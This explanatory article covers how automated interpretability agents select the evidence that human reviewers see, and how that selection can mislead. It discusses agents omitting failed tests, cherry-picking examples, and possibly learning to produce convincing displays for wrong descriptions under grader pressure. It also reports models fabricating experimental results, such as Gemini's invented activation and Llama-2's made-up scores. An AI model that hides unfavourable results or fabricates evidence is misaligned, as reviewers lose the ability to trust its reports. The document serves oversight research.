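# Examples chosen by automated interpretability agents as evidence for human reviewers

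## How interpretability agents produce the examples that reviewers see

Interpretability research examines the inner workings of AI models to find out what they have learned and why they behave as they do. Researchers first did this largely by hand. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how they inspected artificial neurons one at a time and found, for example, some that tracked quotation marks or brackets in a text. Models now contain millions of neurons, too many to inspect this way, and researchers have passed more and more of the work to other AI systems. An automated interpretability agent is an AI system that designs and runs experiments on another model and reports how that model, or one of its parts, behaves. The report usually includes a few striking images or texts as evidence. A reviewer who must decide whether to believe the finding may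 see little beyond those examples. How well they support the finding depends on how the agent obtained them and what it left out.

### Units, activations and exemplars

The subject model is the model under study. A unit is one measurable component of it, such as a neuron in an image classifier. For each input, a unit produces a number, called its activation, that measures how strongly the unit responds. An exemplar is an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, that illustrates what the unit responds to. The agent's description states this in words, for instance "wheels on cars". Researchers also work with features, which are directions in a model's internal activity that they treat as single components. They usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the activity using many components, only a few of which are active at once.

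In a prompt from *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a language model receives captions of image patches from a collection of bird photographs, each with the activation of one component on a scale from 0 to 10. Values above 5 count as a strong response. The language model must work out from these pairs what the component responds to. For example, a patch of lush green grass scored 5 and a patch of blue sky with white clouds scored 6. Based on these two pairs alone, the component could respond to the outdoors, large areas of even colour, or whatever lies behind the bird.

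### One-shot labelling and agents that experiment

The simplest automated method is one-shot labelling, in which a language model writes a description from a fixed set of results and runs no further experiments. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses this method. For each feature, its pipeline sends a language model up to five of the inputs with the highest activations in a single call. The model must complete the phrase "this neuron activates for ..." in one short sentence, under the guidelines "be specific; no hedging", which leave no room to express doubt. The call includes no inputs that activated the feature only weakly, though a later step checks the description against held-out and random examples.

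An agent can ask for more data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) describes a one-shot system and an agent, both built on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain internal components of language models. The one-shot system received the results of every available measurement on 10 prompts at once. The agent proposed three to five hypotheses per round, requested the next experiments itself, and ended the run by returning a final hypothesis without requesting another test. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component.

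A one-shot labeller selects its evidence by the same rule for every unit, and reviewers can read that rule in the method section. An agent selects evidence as it works, differently for each unit, and its early results influence which results it produces later.

### How MAIA worked

The Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent (MAIA) is an early agent of this type, and its developers published its instructions and tools in full. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) presented it in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024) as the first agent, to their knowledge, that could interpret deep networks with images as well as text. They argued on the project's web page, MIT CSAIL's *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), that one-shot labelling yields hypotheses rather than causal explanations,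 covers a limited set of inputs and is often imprecise.

MAIA ran on GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model that accepted images and text. The team gave GPT-4V the documentation for a small library of Python functions and then a prompt that set the task. GPT-4V replied with a short program. The team's software ran the program on the subject model and returned numbers and pictures. GPT-4V then revised a written list of hypotheses and wrote the next program.

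For each image, one function returned the unit's highest activation anywhere in the image and a copy with everything darkened except the region that activated the unit most. Other functions supplied the images. The first searched ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and returned the 15 images with the highest activations, called "dataset exemplars". Another used the image model Stable Diffusion to generate images from written prompts. A third made pairs of images, an original and an edited version, so that GPT-4V could change one thing and compare the two activations.

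MIT CSAIL's news article about the project, *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, describes this process for one unit. The unit's 15 dataset exemplars showed people in formal dress and close-ups of chins and necks. MAIA listed facial expressions, chins and neckties as possible causes of the activation and tested each with generated and edited pictures. Adding a bow tie to an image of a face raised the activation. The exemplars could not have separated the tie's effect from the chin's, since the two appeared together. An agent can separate them by editing an image, which is its main advantage over a one-shot labeller.

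Rott Shaham and colleagues anticipated that GPT-4V's existing hypotheses might bias how it interpreted its results, so they added functions that passed images to a new instance of GPT-4V without the history of earlier experiments. This second instance described the clear regions of single images or summarised what a group of images had in common. Withholding the hypothesis removes one source of bias, but the second instance still received only images that the first had selected. MAIA also chose when to use the second instance, and the team observed that it did so when earlier hypotheses had failed or when the images combined several concepts. MAIA was therefore less likely to run this blind check on a hypothesis that seemed to be succeeding, where confirmation bias would do the most harm.

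### Where selection enters

Selection starts with the choice of units, before the first experiment. To measure accuracy, Rott Shaham and colleagues drew 100 units at random from the layers of each of three vision models, so the average scores do not depend on anyone picking interesting cases. Other uses start from a ranking. In the system described in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), one sub-agent extracts features and identifies those that mark a category, and another explains the top-ranked features or those the user requests. These descriptions are weak evidence of how well the method would explain an ordinary feature.

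MAIA's retrieval function computed a unit's activation on each of the 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set and kept the 15 (0.03%) with the highest activations. These images show only the unit's strongest responses, although the documentation given to GPT-4V described the result as one that "represents the typical behavior of the neuron on real images". If a unit responded very strongly to bow ties and moderately to a hundred other things, the function would return 15 pictures of bow ties, just as it would for a unit that responded only to bow ties. The darkened regions narrow the evidence further by hiding the parts of each picture that contributed less to the activation. The designers built this selection into the tool, and MAIA only called it, often as its first step.

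GPT-4V wrote the prompts for the generated images, so it mostly tested what it had already thought of. If no hypothesis mentioned umbrellas, it had no reason to request a picture of one. The team instructed it to be creative and to test both general and specific concepts, but their prompt also contained the line "Only update your hypotheses if image activation values are higher than previous experiments." Taken literally, this means GPT-4V should not revise a hypothesis when an image that should have activated the unit fails to, although that is the most useful result a test can give. In the same prompt, the team told GPT-4V to continue until it had proved or disproved every hypothesis, which requires attention to such failures. These instructions conflicted, and only a transcript would show which one GPT-4V followed for a given unit.

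The image tools also introduced errors. Stable Diffusion was unreliable when a prompt asked for something to be absent, as in a flagpole without a flag, and the editing model sometimes changed the wrong object or too much of the picture. In the documentation's examples, the log uses the prompt as the image's title. An image could therefore fail to match its title, and a reviewer who read only the titles and numbers would mistake a failed test for a valid one.

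MAIA had to end each experiment by calling a function that logged images, activations and any notes. Rott Shaham and colleagues let it choose what to log, and gave as an example data that clearly supports or refutes a hypothesis. Unlogged results were unavailable in later experiments, so the log served as MAIA's working memory as well as a record. If MAIA left out an ambiguous result, such as a middling activation on an image the hypothesis did not cover, the record would lack that result and MAIA would later reason from a cleaner set of results than it had obtained. This could happen without any intent to mislead, if MAIA kept only the results that looked clear.

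MAIA also decided when to stop experimenting. Its instructions allowed a final description only once it was confident in its hypothesis "after proving it in multiple experiments", but they set no minimum number of images and required no particular kind of counter-test. The function that retrieved the exemplars could set an activation threshold, and the log then included an instruction to keep experimenting while MAIA's activations stayed below that threshold. This protects against settling for weak evidence, but it also makes a very high activation look like a sufficient reason to stop.

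The amount of testing a unit needs varies widely. Eight human interpretability researchers who used the same functions on a quarter of the units took a median of 7 interactions per unit, and up to 39 on hard ones. Designers can also make the stopping rule more cautious. In a separate task, MAIA had to judge whether units in a dog classifier responded to a single breed regardless of background. The team told it to run more tests if it saw any sign of a second breed or of dependence on the background, and to answer "spurious" when unsure. Under that rule, most errors should be rejections of good units. The rule for ordinary descriptions did not favor caution in this way.

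**Reporting.** MAIA's final output was a description and a shorter label. The team asked for a description that was complete and "selective", such as "dogs running on the grass" rather than just "dog". The format had no place for failed hypotheses, the number of images tested, or a statement of confidence. Haklay and colleagues asked their newer agent for a concise description and also a brief summary of the key evidence. That summary is still a selection from some 14 tool calls, made by the same agent that holds the hypothesis.

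**Reruns.** A user who gets no answer, or a poor one, can run the agent again. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), which tested MAIA with the newer GPT-4o in place of GPT-4V, reports repeating the runs for about 10 units of one vision model and about 20 of another because the first runs produced no description. Filling such gaps is fairly harmless, but a reviewer couldn't tell from a description alone whether someone had repeated runs until the result looked convincing.

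The last people to choose examples are those who write about the agent. MIT CSAIL describes the example experiments on its MAIA project page as excerpts meant to show the tools in use. It adds that MAIA often ran many more experiments before reaching a conclusion, and points readers to a browser with the full logs. This is fair warning, but a visitor who only looks at the pictures will get a neater impression than the logs would give. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) goes further. It presents an agent that explains odd behaviour in language models by editing prompts, labels its four showpiece examples "hand-selected", and links them to 20 investigations picked at random so that readers can compare the best cases with the usual ones.

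### The underwater image

Rott Shaham and colleagues describe a case in which several of these choices together led MAIA to describe a unit too narrowly. MAIA had the unit's dataset exemplars, then generated an underwater image that drew a stronger response than any of them. It took this image as definitive, stopped experimenting, and wrote a description specific to it. The team reports that MAIA sometimes did this when a generated image drew a stronger response than the exemplars, but does not say how often.

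MAIA could have generated more underwater scenes with different contents, or used the editing function to replace the water with another background and see whether the activation fell. Either test might have shown that the water was incidental. An image can produce a unit's highest recorded activation for reasons that have little to do with the image's most obvious property. The 15 exemplars were also still evidence about the unit, even though the new image scored higher.

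The team classifies the case as confirmation bias. The MIT CSAIL news article distinguishes wrongly confirming an initial hypothesis from drawing premature conclusions from minimal evidence, and the underwater case fits the second better. The instructions probably contributed too. GPT-4V was told to revise its hypotheses only when activations rose, to continue while they stayed low, and to make its description very specific. An underwater picture with a record activation satisfied all three. Rott Shaham and colleagues do not trace the error to their prompt, and a more careful model might have kept testing under the same instructions, so it is unclear how much of the error came from the design and how much from GPT-4V itself.

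In this case, a reviewer would have received a vivid picture, a high activation and a precise label that matched the picture. The picture and the activation were genuine. The team saw a cruder failure when they tried Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro in place of GPT-4V. After a test with a picture of a dog on grass, Gemini reported an activation of 14.21 for a picture of a cat that nobody had generated. Checking a report against the stored images and activations will catch an invented result like this, but it would not have caught the problem with the underwater image. To find that problem, a reviewer would have to notice that the agent tried no other images after the underwater one.

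MAIA's descriptions of both artificial and real units were often about as good as those of human experts, but its developers wrote that it still needed human steering to avoid confirmation bias and conclusions from small samples, and human supervision to catch failures of image generation and editing. They also warned that MAIA finding no problem in a model is not evidence that there is none. The advice is sound, but a supervisor needs to see the run to follow it. Someone who receives only the description and a few exemplars can't tell whether the sample was too small.

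### Agents of 2025 and 2026

Newer agents change several of these steps. The agent in *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) still starts from the texts with the highest activations, but it pursues several explanations in parallel and adds each test text, with its activation, to a running record. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) accept a description of what triggers a feature only if at least 80% of near-miss inputs leave the feature inactive. These inputs are close in meaning to the description but fall outside it. Karvonen and colleagues keep every edited prompt with its outputs and have a separate judge model score how well the experiments support the explanation.

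## What a selected example can and cannot prove

A reviewer who sees five images that all activate a unit can't judge how much they prove without knowing how the agent chose them. Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. A ratio of 10 multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 10, while a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

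### Five images under two selection rules

Suppose an agent describes a unit as a mask detector. If the description is good, 90% of mask images activate the unit, but if it is bad, only 20% do, perhaps because the unit responds to feathers instead and some masks have them. The agent shows five mask images, all of which activated the unit.

If the agent picked five mask images at random, tested no others and showed every result, the chance that all five activate the unit is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, under the good description and 0.2⁵, or 0.032%, under the bad one. The ratio is about 1,845 to 1, so a reviewer who began with even odds should end up more than 99.9% confident in the good description.

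Suppose the agent tested 40 mask images and showed five that worked. It can produce this display whenever at least five of the 40 activate the unit. That is practically certain under the good description and about 92% likely under the bad one, where the agent can expect about eight activations. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.08, which raises a 50% probability that the good description is right to only 52%.

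| Mask images tested | Chance of at least five activations if the description is good | Same chance if it is bad | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 0.03% | 1,845 |
| 6 | 89% | 0.16% | 554 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 3.3% | 30 |
| 20 | almost 100% | 37% | 2.7 |
| 40 | almost 100% | 92% | 1.08 |

A mask image that fails to activate the unit is eight times as likely under the bad description (80%) as under the good one (10%), so each hidden failure the reviewer learns of divides the ratio in favour of the good description by eight. Five successes with three failures still favour the good description by 3.6 to 1, but a fourth failure would make the evidence favour the bad one. With all 40 results, 24 or more activations would favour the good description and 23 or fewer the bad one, and five chosen successes are compatible with either outcome.

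Reviewers often don't know how the agent chose its examples. Suppose a reviewer thinks it 90% likely that the five images were a complete random sample and 10% likely that the agent picked them from 40, and that these probabilities are the same whether or not the agent's description is correct. The likelihood ratio is then about 7, compared with 1,845 for a sample known to be random. Even a 1% chance of selection reduces it to about 62, so a perfect display loses most of its value as evidence unless the reviewer is nearly certain that the images weren't selected.

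The agent's motive affects this calculation only if it changes the rule for selecting examples. The ratio is 1.08 whether a retrieval function kept five successes automatically, the agent thought the other 35 results were uninformative, or the agent wanted to hide them. But suppose an agent shows five random results when its description is good and picks five successes from 40 when the description is bad. The reviewer would then see five successes 59% of the time with the good description and 92% of the time with the bad one, so seeing them counts slightly against the description.

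### Four sources of selection

The reason for the selection doesn't change the arithmetic, but it affects what a reviewer can do about it. The simplest reason is the design of the tools. *AnyBottle* (2026), which uses a version of MAIA to label visual concepts, gives the agent the real images with the highest activations before it runs any experiment. Reviewers can allow for a fixed, published rule like this fairly easily. Designers can also leave more of the choice to the agent. MAIA's tools displayed their results in preset formats. SAIA, an agent built on MAIA's interface and presented in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), has a single function that lets it log and display any text or images from its experiments in whatever format it chooses. This makes the agent more capable, but readers can no longer tell from a published description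 of the tool which results it will show.

An agent that commits early to a hypothesis can distort the evidence even when it reports every result. Suppose a feathered carnival mask activated the unit, and the agent then tests only five more mask images and shows all five. It may have requested five more feathered carnival masks. If 90% of such images would activate the unit under a good description and 80% under the bad one, five activations are only 0.9⁵ / 0.8⁵, or about 1.8, times as likely under the good description. The reviewer would find no missing failures in a complete log, and would have to notice that the agent tested no plain masks.

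An agent's instructions can encourage it to look for counterexamples or to discount them. Haklay and colleagues told their agent to design experiments that could falsify its hypotheses and to try prompts outside the original set. The agent did so, in one case replacing the people in a sentence about giving with a company and a client to see whether the component it was studying still behaved the same way. But the same instructions set the ultimate goal as one "unified hypothesis" covering the majority of prompts. If a component does two jobs, an agent pursuing that goal has a reason to describe the more common one and treat the other as an exception.

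Selection can also come from optimising for a score or approval. A user who reruns an agent until the display looks perfect does this crudely. If each run tests five random mask images, then in 100 such runs a bad description will produce at least one perfect run about 3% of the time, and the ratio for that run falls from 1,845 to about 32. Training can have a similar effect before the run begins. If graders reward reports that look convincing, an agent may learn to produce convincing displays for bad descriptions as well as good ones. The log of any single run may then contain nothing suspicious.

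*Agentic-imodels* (2026) studies a related setting, in which an agent repeatedly revises interpretability tools, and language models grade the results. Scores on held-out tests correlated strongly with performance on later tasks, so they measured something useful. But the paper says it is unclear how well the grades reflect what humans can interpret, and suggests making both the tests and the loop more robust to increasingly sophisticated agents. This warns of an incentive to exploit the tests but doesn't show that an agent has done so.

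An agent is deliberately deceptive if it has grounds to think its description is wrong and chooses examples so that the reviewer will believe it anyway. Confirmation bias, small samples and faulty image tools account for the failures that Rott Shaham and colleagues describe in MAIA, without any need to assume deception. A reviewer couldn't identify deception from the display alone, because a careless agent could show the same five images. A careless agent may report its failures when asked, but a deceptive one could omit them again or classify failed tests as irrelevant. The software that runs the experiments, rather than the agent, should therefore keep the record of them.

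### What one example can establish

Some claims need only one example, however it was selected. A single genuine failure proves that a classifier can fail on such an image, even if the agent searched a long time for it. Rott Shaham and colleagues gave MAIA this type of task when they asked it to find settings in which ResNet-152, an image classifier, assigned relatively low probabilities to images of a given class. A reviewer of such a failure has to check that the image matches the agent's description and that the classifier gives the same output again. The number of earlier attempts matters only for estimating how common the failure is.

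MAIA found that the classifier behaved uniformly for some classes, such as flagpoles, but the strength of that general claim depends on which images MAIA tried. The same search can therefore provide conclusive evidence of a failure but only weak evidence that there are none.

A single example can refute a strict general claim. If a picture of a bus activates the unit, "this unit responds only to masks" is false, even if the agent had to search through thousands of pictures to find the bus. An edited pair of images can also show causation. If removing the mask and changing nothing else lowers the activation, the mask contributed to the activation in that picture, but it may not do so in others.

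"This unit detects masks" is a much stronger claim. It implies that most masks activate the unit, that most other things don't, and that the unit responds to the mask itself rather than to something that often appears with it, such as a face. Five selected masks provide almost no evidence that most masks activate the unit, as the calculation showed, and no evidence that most other things don't, because the display contains only masks. Adding more pictures chosen by the same rule would not help.

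Earlier researchers had labelled one component of the language model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token (a word or piece of a word) just before the current one. When the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this pattern, Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. About 63 passages therefore fit the label, far more than any report would print. Any one of them proves that the component can behave this way, but even all 63 can't show that it usually does.

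Exemplars with the highest activations support one general claim, because the retrieval tool searches a whole collection. If all 15 of a unit's dataset exemplars show masks, a reviewer can conclude that nothing else in the collection activated the unit more strongly, but can't assume that the unit's weaker responses are also to masks.

### The economics of selective disclosure

Economists have studied how a reader should respond when someone with a stake in the outcome decides what to disclose. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modelled a salesman who earns more commission the more the buyer purchases, and who may conceal data about the product but may not misreport them. Milgrom proved that in equilibrium, when each side correctly anticipates the other, the salesman discloses everything relevant to the purchase.

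This result holds because the buyer is sceptical and assumes that anything the salesman withholds is as unfavourable as it could be. The salesman can always disclose everything, so he never makes a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate of quality than full disclosure would. But a buyer who understands the salesman's strategy can't overestimate quality on average. The reports therefore can't raise the estimate at all, since there would be no underestimates to offset an overestimate.

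A reviewer could treat an agent the same way. If the reviewer knew that the agent had tested 40 masks and shown five, they would count the other 35 as failures and reject the description. An agent with 36 successes would then have good reason to show all 36. But this works only if the reviewer knows how many masks the agent tested. Milgrom points out that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggested studying the case in which the buyer can't verify how much data the salesman has, but did not analyze it. A reviewer who receives five pictures and no count is in that position and can't tell whether the agent left out 35 results or none.

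Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few observations. In one equilibrium, the salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that no other observation is better than the worst one shown. If activations are graded and the weakest of 15 exemplars scored 4, a reviewer can likewise infer that no other image scored above 4. But if the results record only whether the unit activated, the reviewer learns nothing about the other images, because every image shown activated the unit and the rest could have too.

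Selection can help the reader. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic sample selection*, found that the highest results from a larger set can be more or less informative than the same number of random results, depending on how the data are distributed. Their 2018 working paper of the same name explains the simplest case, in which each observation equals an unknown true value plus random noise, and the reader sees only the highest of *k* observations. A reader who knows *k* can subtract the expected exaggeration, so how informative the highest observation is depends on how much it varies from one set to the next.

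When noise is normally distributed, the highest of ten observations has a standard deviation about 0.59 times that of a single random observation, so it gives a better estimate of the true value. Exponential noise has a thicker upper tail, and the highest of ten has a standard deviation about 1.24 times that of a single observation, so it gives a worse estimate. The Gumbel distribution is the boundary between these cases. Selecting the highest of *k* observations adds exactly log *k* to the noise and leaves the shape of its distribution unchanged, so a reader who subtracts log *k* gets an estimate as good as one from a single random observation.

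Di Tillio and colleagues find that, for samples of any size, selection helps if the logarithm of the noise's reverse hazard rate is concave, and hurts if the logarithm is convex and the noise has no upper limit. The reverse hazard rate is *f*/*F*, where *f* is the probability density of the noise and *F* is its cumulative distribution. With normal noise, showing only results above a fixed threshold leaves even a reader who knows the threshold worse off, although this rule seems similar to showing the highest few.

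These favourable results apply only partly to interpretability. They depend on the observations shown to the reader differing from those left out only by noise, but a unit's strongest responses may differ in kind from its ordinary ones, as in the bow-tie example. Correcting for the number of images would not reveal what else such a unit responds to.

Selection can do more harm when results are yes-or-no. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) analyses a model of clinical trials in which every quantity takes one of two values. An evaluator who demands strong evidence before approving a treatment is worse off when researchers report selectively or choose subjects who are likely to respond well. A less demanding evaluator can gain from that choice of subjects, because bad news from a favourable sample is especially convincing. By the same reasoning, a reviewer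 should take it seriously when an agent searches hard for mask images that activate a unit and finds only weak responses.

A reader generally learns less when unsure how much selection took place. The 2018 working paper proves that, with Gumbel noise, a reader who doesn't know *k* does strictly worse than one who does. The loss is not always large, however. With normal noise and an equal chance of seeing one random result or the better of two, a reader who doesn't start out strongly inclined to accept still often does better than with one random result. Even a reader unaware of the selection can gain if they start out sufficiently inclined to reject, because the selected result corrects some wrong rejections while causing few wrong acceptances. These results describe ideal decision rules. *Persuasion Bias in Science: An Experiment on Strategic Sample Selection* tested the 2017 model in a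 laboratory and found that evaluators departed significantly from the theory.

### What reviewers need to know, and whether reports provide it

To apply this scepticism, a reviewer needs to know how many matching inputs the agent tested and how it chose the ones it showed. The standard output of an interpretability agent often omits both. Neither MAIA's original output format nor the one in *AnyBottle* has a place for a count. For *AnyBottle*, a reader can only work out a rough upper limit from the paper's settings. The prompt recommends experiments of one to three images or edits, and the software tells the agent to conclude after 25 rounds, so a long run might involve about 75 test images. If all 75 showed masks, a bad description would yield at least five successes more than 99.9% of the time, so five chosen successes would be almost no evidence that the description is good.

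The count of tool calls that Haklay and colleagues publish can understate the number of inputs, because one call can cover several prompts (the example in their instructions covers five). More usefully, their agent receives 20 prompts that it didn't write, with instructions to run its experiments on all of them. If the agent reported that its description held on 17 of the 20, that would be informative because it didn't choose the prompts. But the reviewer sees such a figure only if the agent includes it in its summary.

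The stored records behind some reports, such as MAIA's public logs, are better evidence. A reviewer can use them to count the failures, or have a script draw five of the 40 mask images at random and show all five, whether or not they activated the unit. If the 40 were a fair sample of masks and all five activated the unit, the ratio would return to 1,845 to 1. If the agent had requested 40 feathered masks, a random draw from them would still be an unfair sample of masks, and someone other than the agent would have to choose new images.

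## Tests on artificial systems whose true behaviour is known

Nobody knows for certain what a unit in a trained model responds to, so reviewers can't be sure an agent's description is correct, even with a complete log. Researchers can avoid this problem by building an artificial system and choosing its behaviour. If they program a unit to respond to trains or musical instruments, a description that mentions only trains is half right, even if the pictures of trains that come with it are good. They can also identify exactly which parts of the behaviour the agent's examples don't cover.

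Artificial systems also make it harder for an agent to rely on memory, because a function that a script generated for a test has no published explanation to remember. Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind the agent that Haklay and colleagues tested, showed signs of having memorised published answers on at least one task.

### Functions with planted exceptions

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of 2,275 small functions. An agent can give each function an input and see the output, but can't see its code. A thousand functions are numeric, such as a straight line or a sine wave. Another thousand change strings of letters, for example by reversing a word, and 70% of these combine several operations. The remaining 275 imitate parts of a language model. Of these, 200 score how closely a word relates to one or two hidden concepts, such as road transport, and 75 apply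 a factual rule, such as giving a country's capital.

Many functions contain exceptions. About 15% of the numeric ones return random values over part of their range, and 50 of the 75 factual rules return "undefined" for one group of inputs, such as countries in South America.

The agent had to describe each function in words and, for numeric and string functions, write a program that reproduced it. A numeric program passed if its average squared error was less than a tenth of the average squared value of the true function. For string functions, the team checked for exact matches on ten test inputs. They scored most descriptions by having a second language model read each one and pick which of three input-output pairs belonged to the function.

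The best agent, built on GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Its programs succeeded for 33% of numeric functions and 23% of string functions, yet its descriptions of the string functions scored 82% on the recognition test. A vague description can do well on that test because it only has to fit the true pair better than two pairs from other functions. A reviewer who checks a description against a few typical examples applies a similarly lenient test.

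The agent almost never found the exceptions to the factual rules, although its instructions warned that there might be some. Schwettmann and colleagues think it probably tried too few inputs. About 12 of the world's 195 or so countries are in South America, so ten countries picked at random would include none of them about half the time. The agent could then honestly report ten results that all fit "gives the country's capital". A description that omitted the exception could still score 80%, because only two of the ten test questions for each of these rules concerned it.

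In two of the paper's transcripts, the agent's description doesn't match its own results. In one, a numeric function dropped from 9.7 to 0.7 around *x* = 5.7. GPT-4 tested every whole number from −50 to 50 and got 8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6 and 1.23 at 7. It then wrote that the drop came between −6 and 0, an error anyone would have caught by comparing the description with the data.

The other transcript is closer to the problem that reviewers face. The hidden concept was road transport, and GPT-4 tested 25 words before concluding that the function responded to ground transportation vehicles. It listed car, bus, motorcycle and scooter as examples of high scores, and helicopter, submarine and spaceship as examples of low scores. It left out the two results that fitted "ground transportation" worst, which were bicycle at 0.41 and train at only 0.13. The train result pointed to the correct, narrower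 answer. Nothing in the transcript suggests that GPT-4 meant to mislead, but someone who saw only the final description would have had no reason to ask about trains.

GPT-4 also had trouble finding relevant inputs. It tended to start with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal little about a function that responds to arachnids or *The New York Times*. When the team instead gave it ten ready-made inputs with their outputs, two related to the concept and eight unrelated, its score on the concept functions rose from 56% to 89% without any experiments. Letting it experiment as well did not improve that score, but raised its score on factual rules from 74% to 92%. The comparison favours one-shot labelling, because the ready-made inputs came from lists that people had written knowing the answer, which nobody could do for a real unit.

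Weaker models often skipped the experiments. Llama-2 made up scores for "dog", "tree", "car" and "house" without calling the function, then concluded that the function, which was built to respond to journalism, responded to physical objects.

### MAIA's 85 artificial vision units

Rott Shaham and colleagues applied the same idea to images. They built 85 artificial units by combining an object detector, which searches an image for whatever a text label names, with a second model that outlines what the detector finds. About half respond to a single concept, such as stripes. Either-or units respond to either of two concepts, such as trains or instruments, and conditional units respond to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. MAIA investigated them with the same tools it used on real units.

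Ten online workers then judged each comparison by choosing which of two descriptions better matched the true label. For a unit that responded to tails, the choice might be between "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals". The judges preferred MAIA's descriptions in 73% of trials against MILAN, an earlier captioning model that describes a unit's exemplars without running experiments. They preferred MAIA's descriptions to those of human experts in 53% of trials, and the experts' descriptions to MILAN's in 83%.

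The experts labelled only a quarter of the units, or about 21. Ten judges per unit gives roughly 210 choices, so the 95% margin of error on the 53% would be about seven percentage points even if every choice were independent. The paper reports a margin of 0.1 points, which is far too small for so few choices. The result can't establish that MAIA was better than the experts on these units, and they may well have been equally good. The 73% and 83% also come from different sets of units, so the gap between them is weak evidence of how MAIA compares with experts.

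A preference rate measures how often judges prefer one description to another, not how often that description is accurate. Suppose a unit responds to trains or instruments, and the judges must choose between "trains" and "circular metal objects". Nearly all of them would choose "trains", which would count as a win even though it omits instruments. If both descriptions were wrong, the judges would still have to pick one. MAIA could therefore have won 73% of trials while describing many units incompletely. The published rates combine all three types of unit, so readers can't tell from them whether MAIA did worse on the either-or units, where striking exemplars of one concept could easily hide the other.

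### An agent that tests its own conclusion

MAIA could stop as soon as it reached a confident conclusion, as it did with the underwater image. SAIA, a later agent built on MAIA's interface, must put its conclusion through a fixed test before stopping. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* describes how SAIA looks for attributes that wrongly influence an image classifier, such as flowers when the classifier is supposed to recognise vases.

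Once SAIA reaches a conclusion, a separate instance of its language model writes prompts for 20 images, all containing the vase. If the conclusion is right, the ten that also contain flowers should score high and the ten without flowers should score low. An image generator makes the pictures, and the classifier scores them. If the two groups' average scores are too close, SAIA receives all 20 results, along with the ten real photographs that scored highest, and reopens the investigation. In one run, it had concluded that a teddy-bear classifier favoured educational settings, but the highest-scoring test images showed a child interacting with the bear, so SAIA revised its hypothesis. Most runs ended after two to four rounds, and the limit was ten.

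SAIA's final test guards against confirmation bias because the agent doesn't write the test images itself and can't drop those that contradict its hypothesis. Language models often fail to run tests that could prove them wrong when the choice is left to them. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, counting versions with and without step-by-step reasoning separately. Each model received three numbers that fitted a hidden rule, and had to find the rule by proposing more triples and learning whether each one fitted. The models mostly proposed triples that agreed with their current guess. The reasoning version of Qwen3-32B, for example, proposed about seven of these for every triple that its guess ruled out. Models that tried more triples their guess ruled out found the rule more often.

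Prompting models to consider opposites, or to look for a rule and its complement together, raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. These averages match those of the six models that reasoned before answering. Among the five that answered directly, the prompt to look for a rule and its complement lowered average success from about 19% to 13%. Instructions to seek counterexamples therefore help only some models, which is a reason to build the search for counterexamples into the software, as SAIA's developers did.

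SAIA was tested on 130 artificial classifiers, each built to depend on one planted attribute. Each classifier combines an object detector with a second model that checks for that attribute. If the object is present but the attribute is missing, the classifier lowers its score by an amount that depends on a parameter α.

The paper defines α inconsistently. In the main text, the classifier multiplies its score by α, yet a higher α is supposed to mean a stronger dependency. Multiplying a score of 0.80 by 0.9 only lowers it to 0.72, which indicates a weak dependency. The dependency would be strong if α were the share of the score that the classifier removes, since the score would then fall to 0.08. An appendix describes α = 1.0 as no discount, but also describes values above 0.5 as high to extreme discounts. A reader can't interpret the paper's comparisons between strong and weak dependencies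 without knowing which definition the software used.

SAIA's descriptions became more accurate over successive rounds at predicting whether a new image would score high or low. This happened at both values of α that the team tested, so the improvement doesn't depend on the definition. The descriptions came close to the accuracy of the true ones, and were more accurate than those from one-shot labelling or from a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and language model.

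Some improvement was to be expected, since the measure closely resembles the test that SAIA must pass before it can stop. But SAIA also beat the best of ten independent MAIA-style runs, chosen by the same measure, so the gain didn't come only from having more attempts. A more independent check showed a much smaller advantage. GPT-4, given the true description, chose SAIA's description over each rival's in about 60% of comparisons at one of the two settings.

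SAIA did worse when a dependency went against a stereotype, as with an apron detector that responded more strongly to men, although here too it improved over the rounds. Its developers suspect that biases in the underlying language model narrowed the hypotheses it considered. The image generator was also biased, and almost always drew a man when asked for "a person wearing a tie". An agent that never asks for a woman in a tie would therefore get almost only pictures of men, and could miss that the detector responds more strongly to women. A reviewer who also expects tie wearers to be men might see nothing odd in those pictures.

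In another test, the team varied how often the generator drew men. In every condition, SAIA correctly found that a tie detector depended on men, but it needed more rounds when the generator also favoured men, presumably because SAIA had fewer images of women for comparison.

### When the first answer is only half of it

SAIA's developers also built ten classifiers with two planted attributes each. Five gave a full score only if both attributes were present, and the other five if either was. For example, one bench detector required a wooden bench on a beach, while another accepted any bench that was wooden or on a beach.

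| Classifier needs | Agent | Found both | Found one | Found neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both attributes | SAIA | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
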